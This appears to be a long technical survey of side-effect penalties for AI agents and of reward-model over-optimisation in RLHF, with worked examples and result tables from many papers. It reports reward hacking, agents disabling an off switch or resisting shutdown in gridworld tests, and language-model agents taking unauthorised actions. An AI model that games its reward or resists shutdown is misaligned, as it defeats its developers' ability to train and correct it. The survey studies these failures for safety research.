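Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The direct route takes five steps and breaks a vase, and a detour takes seven. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and the impact penalty subtracts λ per unit of impact, with a broken vase counting as 1 unit. The direct route loses 5 + λ and the detour loses 7, so the penalty changes the plan only if λ exceeds 2. If the reward already subtracted 3 for a broken vase, the robot would take the detour without any penalty. If the direct route were harmless,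 no value of λ would change the plan.

A large λ can also prevent useful work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. Suppose an omelette is worth 10 and breaking three eggs counts as 3 units of impact. If λ exceeds 3.3, the robot won't make the omelette. A designer who wants one λ for both tasks must choose a value between 2 and 3.3.

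### Two measures of impact

A simple measure of impact is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. Its flaw is that any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no further charge. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

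R(x; y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y and γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the best available chance of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = (1/number of states) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a room has three vases and a state records only which are broken. All eight possible states are reachable while the vases are intact. At γ = 1, breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

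Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent n auxiliary goals besides its task. In the averaged form that later work uses, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. If three goals would be worth 10, 8 and 6 after inaction, and 10, 3 and 5 after breaking a vase, the average change is 2.

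The auxiliary goals needn't resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They suggest this works because the values of different goals are correlated. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) also penalizes gained ones. The difference matters when an agent expects people to switch it off. Disabling the off switch would make the agent far more able to pursue every goal, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize doing so. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

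### What to compare with

Both measures depend on the baseline. The easiest choice is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes that others make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

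Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a precise test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty (or the bonus for preserving options) remains. If any policy then does better than the default course of action, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They prove that a method based on future tasks passes this test in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

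An impact penalty with an inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline prevents interference but can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as impact. If the penalty is 1 per step for the remaining 18 steps, the robot earns a total of 32 by leaving the vase safe. It earns nearly 50 if it collects the reward and immediately puts the vase back on the belt.

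Turner and colleagues addressed this in *Conservative Agency* with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies to each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. A vase dropped from a high building is still intact one step later, so the comparison must also simulate what would follow if the agent then stopped acting.

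Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how the stepwise penalty can fail too. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

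*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Closing the door undoes a step the agent took toward its goal, whereas returning the vase to the belt defeats the goal's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent while the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no distinct point of completion, that a large enough reward may make the agent ignore side effects of the completed state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

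Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a stepwise penalty wouldn't penalise such a car for spilling coffee, since the crash would spill it anyway. In a later paper, they replied that the baseline is only meant to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. A designer still has to find a suitable baseline for the car. *Low impact agency* considers a compromise that uses a limited window of future inaction, but finds that offsetting can still occur within the window and that harm after it isn't counted.

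### Ablations in gridworlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested each measure with each baseline in small simulated grid worlds. In the table, 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. In the box world, taking the shortest path means pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
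| Relative reachability or AUP, starting state | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Relative reachability or AUP, inaction | near 1 | 0 in most versions | near 1 |
| Relative reachability or AUP, stepwise inaction | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | near 1 | near 1 | 0 |

The agent without a penalty already behaved well in the sushi and vase worlds, so a penalty could add little there, and a badly chosen one caused the failure it was meant to prevent. Penalties had a large benefit only in the box world. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength by how well the agent scored on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A designer with an incomplete reward usually doesn't have that score.

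*Conservative Agency* reports a similar ablation on five worlds. The agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet moving towards a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
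| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, no simulation of delayed effects | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage over relative reachability mainly to its baseline and its use of absolute changes. They expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used both.

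The off-switch test shows why simulating delayed effects matters. Shutdown comes after two steps, so an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Comparing only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, but with the discount factor of 0.996 used in the test, the full difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

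In these experiments, the designers divided the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction. Reaching the task's goal ends the episode and reduces all those values to zero, so the scaled penalty equals λ. The reward for finishing is 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### SafeLife

These worlds have a few dozen states, and each tests one known side effect. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but fragile green patterns nearby do not affect the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before designers could apply them to large, changing environments.

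*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. After a million steps of learning to pursue this goal, the agent trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

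The experiments measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
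| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A penalty can never raise the task reward of a perfectly optimised policy. These policies were far from perfect, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn by giving it extra feedback. That benefit would not come from caution. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of PPO's side effects, a smaller reduction than in the table. Results varied with the randomly generated worlds.

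Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually wandered and earned no reward.

Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made AUP more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They tested agents in the same worlds used for training. A penalty on the finished policy also doesn't prevent damage while the agent is still learning.

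### Harmful changes and the choice of λ

The green cells in SafeLife are worth preserving by definition, but changes in the real world can be harmful, neutral or beneficial, and Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty has to distinguish them. They imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One process releases a tonne of poison and another three tonnes of oxygen, with equal output. With any positive λ, the system chooses the poison, unless λ is so high that it shuts the plant down. AUP can avoid this if its auxiliary goals reflect which waste matters, but then the designer has to specify those values, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

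In a chaotic environment, even walking across a room may eventually change the weather. A system that predicts such effects accurately would assign a large impact to every action. It would do nothing if the penalty weight λ were high, but lowering λ enough to permit harmless changes may also permit it to cause a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that disturbances from other sources average out.

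Turner and colleagues suggested in *Conservative Agency* that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be narrow enough to miss. In the vase and omelette example, a designer who starts at 10 and lowers λ by 3 at a time goes from 4, where the robot won't cook, to 1, where it breaks the vase.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offer a principled way to set the weight. They assume that the agent doesn't know the true reward but has a probability p of learning it at each step. Until then, its best policy maximises

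average reward(s) − p/(1 − p) · (value attainable after inaction − value attainable from s),

where the averages and values cover all the rewards the designer might have in mind, and future steps count for less as p rises. The weight is about 0.01 if p is 1%, and 0.25 if p is 20%. The caution thus comes from expected value, as in the proofs about uncertain rewards. Unlike AUP, though, this formula pays the agent for gaining options. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent with such an incentive might prevent people from correcting it, a possibility their model leaves out.

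### Language-model agents

Few researchers have tested impact penalties on language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several other models, called overseers. The agent and the overseers all rate each available action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe default.

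The method also adjusts λ during use. After each action, λ changes by 0.1 × (loss − target), where the loss is 1 for an avoidable violation and 0 otherwise. With a target of 15%, an avoidable violation raises λ by 0.085 and any other action lowers it by 0.015.

The experiments tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with a different ethical concern. The results for one game cover ten runs of 100 steps.

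| Rule | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A mild penalty removed about two-fifths of the violations with no measurable loss of reward, while the strictest target reduced reward by about a quarter. In a coding test, the method also reduced unwanted outcomes, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

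The game experiment doesn't establish that an impact penalty was necessary. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 already counted the violations in each action, both to choose the safe default and to adjust λ. A designer could subtract this count directly from the agent's rating, but Overman and Bayati didn't test that on these games. They compared their method only with using no penalty and with always choosing the safest action. They also say that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

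Side effects are common enough in current agents to make better tests worthwhile. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others, so asking the user might be a better remedy for many of these errors than a general reluctance to act.

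### When other protection makes the penalty redundant

An impact penalty is redundant if the reward already penalises side effects correctly, as when the robot loses 3 for breaking a vase. In the model from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, it is also redundant if every state leaves the agent equally able to pursue whatever the designer might want, or if the agent will never learn more about the true reward, as with Armstrong's robot on the row of squares. In both cases, preserving options has no benefit and the agent should maximise the average reward.

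Cheap reversal has a similar effect. Suppose the agent can get from the state after its action to the state after inaction in at most k steps, and back again in at most k. The SafeLife paper proves that, for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the two states then differ in value by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.97 and k = 3, the bound is 2.9, compared with a possible 33 for an irreversible change. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is at most 0.29, so it will rarely alter a plan. An agent that edits a copy of a file, for instance, can reverse the change by discarding the copy. But the bound reflects only the time a reversal takes, and a quick reversal may still take a lot of resources. *Low impact agency* points out that reversal can also become harmful if people have since made decisions that rely on the change.

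Another substitute is to infer what people value from the state of the world when the agent starts acting. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, reason that an intact vase in a busy room is evidence that someone has been walking around it. Suppose a person who didn't care about vases would break one on 60% of trips through the room, and a person who did care never would. Finding the vase intact after five trips would then raise the probability that the person cares from 50% to 99%.

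Their algorithm considers the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived and finds the reward that best explains the result. They compared it with relative reachability and with a penalty on any change to the initial features.

| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the way | fails | passes | passes | passes |
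| Leave a moving toy train alone | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Collect apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Use a battery to keep the train running | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The task reward in the battery test did not include the train. With a reward that did, the agent with no penalty succeeded, and the penalised agents succeeded only if the penalty was small. The penalties counted using up a battery as damage, while the inference method took into account that someone had already used one to run the train. The inference method failed with the distant vase, where an impact penalty was still necessary, because the person would never have gone near the vase and so its being intact was no evidence of what they wanted.

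The 2018 paper on relative reachability predicted that relying on the starting state would lead this method to interfere with other processes. This didn't happen with the toy train, because the train's position didn't help explain the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of the environment and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these requirements by using learned models to reproduce a skill in simulated robots from a single observed state, but it didn't test side effects in a home or workplace.

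An agent can also ask the user which side effects are acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of an environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone until the user gives permission. This rule is stricter than a penalty because no reward can override it, but the user can lift it with a single answer.

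Most questions are unnecessary. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet, several boxes and several doors. It needs to ask only about the features that its best plan would change under some combination of answers, which are the carpet, two boxes and one door. If it can ask only a few questions, the algorithm picks the set with the smallest worst-case regret compared with any other set of that size. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search in much less time. It outperformed simpler methods most when the relevant carpets far outnumbered the questions allowed.

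Asking for permission isn't always worthwhile. Permission to break the vase would save the first robot two steps. If it expects a yes 10% of the time, asking saves 0.2 steps on average, so a robot that knows the detour is safe should just take it. Asking is much more useful when the agent knows no safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* addresses this problem by trying to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

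An agent can't ask about a feature that is missing from its model, and the 2018 method assumes that the model is otherwise complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans propose combining the two approaches, so that a high impact penalty prompts the agent to ask for feedback instead of ruling out the action. At a λ that would otherwise stop it from cooking, the robot would ask before making an omelette.

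## Experiments with uncertainty-averse reward models

A robot that is unsure about a carpet can ask its owner, but a chatbot in training produces far too many responses for people to judge. A reward model has to score most of them, and training favours any that it overrates. An uncertainty-averse reward model may be redundant if the developer also averages several reward models or adds a KL penalty, because these measures may prevent the same mistakes.

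### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

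The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150, and by n = 22,000 it is down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

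Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. That gap matters because pessimism is meant to guard against errors that come from limited data.

The fall in gold score also rules out the simplest account of the errors, that they are independent normal noise. With such noise, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy, as in the example from Kwa and colleagues. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true reward.

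### Combining several judges

Suppose three reward models score three responses. The last column subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the scores, with λ = 1.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Y | 4.0, 1.0, 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The mean ranks Y above X because the first judge gave Y a very high score, while the other two rules rank X above Y. The penalty prevents an error if that high score is a mistake, but causes one if it is the only score that reflects how good Y is.

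Now suppose all three judges overrate a bad response, Z, by about the same amount. Z ranks first under every rule. The penalty can help only with errors that differ between judges.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into formulas. Let each judge's error be c + u, where c is the same for all judges and u is independent for each. With J judges,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

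average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across judges. If both variances are 0.5, a single judge has an error variance of 1.0. Averaging five judges lowers it to 0.6, and no number of judges can lower it below 0.5. The disagreement among the five averages 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if there were no shared error at all, and the mean's error variance would then be only 0.1.

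Searching for high scores magnifies the remaining error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance of the score. For 100 candidates, this bound is 3.0 with one judge, 2.4 with five and 2.1 with an unlimited number.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' shared error can't be identified from their scores alone. If a response's true quality is 1 lower and every judge's error on it is 1 higher, the scores stay the same. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs an outside check, such as human judgements or a program that verifies answers.

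Two studies of language models used as judges suggest that their shared errors are large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

The second study also compared two judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. When all pairs of judges have the same correlation ρ, J judges are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Ensembles whose members differ only in their seeds are the easiest to build, but at a correlation of 0.375 they are equivalent to at most about 2.7 independent judges, however many members they have.

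### Noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of reward model ensembles on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

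In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, an ensemble of reward models achieved a higher final gold score than a single proxy, whether its scores were combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. The improvement was up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean over-optimised only with noisy labels, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not over-optimise in either case. Averaging was therefore enough with clean labels, and the extra caution of the other two methods became useful when noise made the individual models less reliable.

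The penalty worked by reducing what the policy could gain from responses that only some of the proxies overrated. With noisy labels, disagreement among the proxies rose during reinforcement learning to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised their mean reward, but to only about 1.2 times when the reward included the penalty.

In reinforcement learning, neither the minimum nor the uncertainty penalty eliminated over-optimisation by itself, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 (the weight is 1/η, so a larger weight is stricter). With a single proxy, a KL penalty alone could also prevent over-optimisation, but it needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score to below that of either combination.

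However, random label flips are a favourable test for an ensemble because they have no pattern for every member to learn. If annotators consistently favour long answers, by contrast, all five models can learn to overrate length.

### Separately pretrained members

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and tried to make the ensemble members more independent. Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of general text before fine-tuning it on comparisons. The team pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

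The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once a search picked out high-scoring responses. Two of the largest models gave the same summary out of 16 the highest score 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original policy, according to a still larger reward model.

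| Scoring rule | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Mean, shared pretraining | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Mean, separate pretraining | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Minimum, separate pretraining | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging and separate pretraining. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement added a percentage point for the smallest models and slightly lowered the result for the larger ones. The penalty was therefore close to redundant for improving average quality once the developer had averaged a varied ensemble.

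Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, while a system trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. The members all rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

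The evaluation probably understates this problem because the larger reward model that judged the results was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

Attaching several final layers, or heads, to one network takes less compute than training several full models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on a shared network reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. But such heads share even more than the fine-tuned models that had the same pretraining, so they are poorly suited to detecting mistakes in what the network has learned about language.

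### When a KL penalty alone did as well

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies at several KL weights. These are the summarisation results for the largest reward models, again as scored by the larger one:

| KL weight | Single model | Mean, separate pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
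| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.75 |

At weights of 0.3 and 0.5, a single model did as well as either ensemble. But those policies scored far below less constrained ones, so a developer who wanted the best summaries would not choose them. At each method's best weight, both ensembles clearly outscored the single model, and subtracting the disagreement improved on the mean alone by only 0.03.

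The choice between a single reward model and an ensemble mattered more with the smallest reward models. In dialogue with a KL weight of 0.025, a single model led to a score of −0.35, compared with 1.22 for the mean of five separately pretrained models and 0.64 for the ensemble with the uncertainty penalty. Raising the KL weight to 0.1 brought these scores to 1.43, 1.51 and 1.34, removing most of the ensemble's advantage.

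Theory predicts the general pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the harm from a faulty proxy grows as its errors grow and as the KL penalty weakens, and that ensembling reduces this harm. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, suggest setting the amount of pessimism from the KL penalty. They replace the scores with

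−(1/η) · log(average of exp(−η · score)).

For small η this is close to the mean, and for large η it approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus η/2 times the variance. At η = 0.1, response Y in the earlier example gets 2.12 and X gets 2.00, so Y wins. At η = 1, Y gets 1.63 and X still gets 2.00, so X wins.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the mean is essentially optimal under a heavy KL penalty. This result depends partly on their using one η, for simplicity, for both the KL penalty and the pessimism, which a developer could set separately. They also derive their formula by imagining an adversary who picks unfavourable rewards. If the developer instead averages the KL-penalised objective over the uncertain reward, only the mean matters, whatever η is, which agrees with the proofs about expected value.

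Small ensembles give unreliable estimates of disagreement. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. A developer might then penalise one response much more than another because of sampling error alone.

A KL penalty helped less in Gao and colleagues' experiments than in these later ones. When the policy had moved a given distance from its starting point, its gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

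### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The ensemble penalty did worse in a recent comparison with newer methods. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models, from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, to summarise posts and follow instructions. They measured how often the results beat reference responses, according to a stronger model:

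| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
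| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty lowered the win rate on all four summarisation tests and raised it on both instruction tests. On the instruction tests, however, it only brought the policy back to about where it had been before reinforcement learning, so a developer could have got a similar result by skipping reinforcement learning.

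The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles because Ono and colleagues kept the total size equal by using three smaller reward models in place of one larger one. However, larger members did not help with the smallest Pythia model. Several of the figures also come from a single run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a 2025 study that retrained reward models over several rounds, gives another reason to expect size to matter. The various ways of combining reward models performed similarly, but the mean and the minimum gained most when the models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters.

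The other two methods in the table need only one reward model. AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the model's last layer. SignCert-PO, which Ono and colleagues propose, computes the smallest change to that layer that would move a response's score from above to below the average for responses to the same prompt. Suppose a response scores 0.2 above the average and its internal features lie a distance of 2 from the average features. A change of size 0.2/2 = 0.1 could then bring its score down to the average. If the method allows for changes of up to 0.05, it halves the response's influence on training.

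SignCert-PO had the best result in every row of the table except one, where another method won with 78.3% and ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as SignCert-PO. Its advantage shrank as the reward model got more data. SignCert-PO did not make the KL penalty redundant, since it helped at KL weights of 0.005 and 0.01, but at 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without it. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using more of the stronger model's judgements than a developer would have.

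A Bayesian head is another way to get uncertainty from one network. It gives the last layer a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, so each response gets a mean score and a variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) similarly uses a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores. With no penalty, training went about as it did with a standard reward model. A penalty weight λ of 10 worked best, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles were much less sensitive to λ.

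Developers can also build the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n would select with it, relative to a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. This tends to lower any high score that the comparisons don't support. On summarization, it raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained on the pessimistic model with no KL penalty moved far from the reference policy and still performed well, so in this experiment the KL penalty, not the pessimism, was redundant.

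None of these methods directly corrects errors in the human comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of the fine-tuned model's usual responses. Because this penalty doesn't rely on disagreement, it could still catch a habit that every judge overrates, provided the habit is also unusual.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026, while other restraints often appeared in one generation of models and were gone by the next. Their disappearance is weak evidence that they were redundant, since developers may also drop a method because it is expensive or hard to tune.

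### Does stricter offline training make reward hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that conservatism can backfire when a developer trains a model in two stages. They first used DPO to train versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences, with KL weights of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured the true reward as the share of correct final answers.

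Their measure of reward hacking starts from the gap

proxy reward/its starting size − true reward/its starting size,

and adds up the gap over the second stage, counting only the times when it is positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the strictest first stage had the most reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues explain this by saying that strict training makes responses less varied, which leaves the policy in a region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

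The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. The formula for the second-stage penalty includes the KL weight from the first stage, so the version with the strictest first stage also had a stricter second stage. Any difference in results could come from either stage or both.

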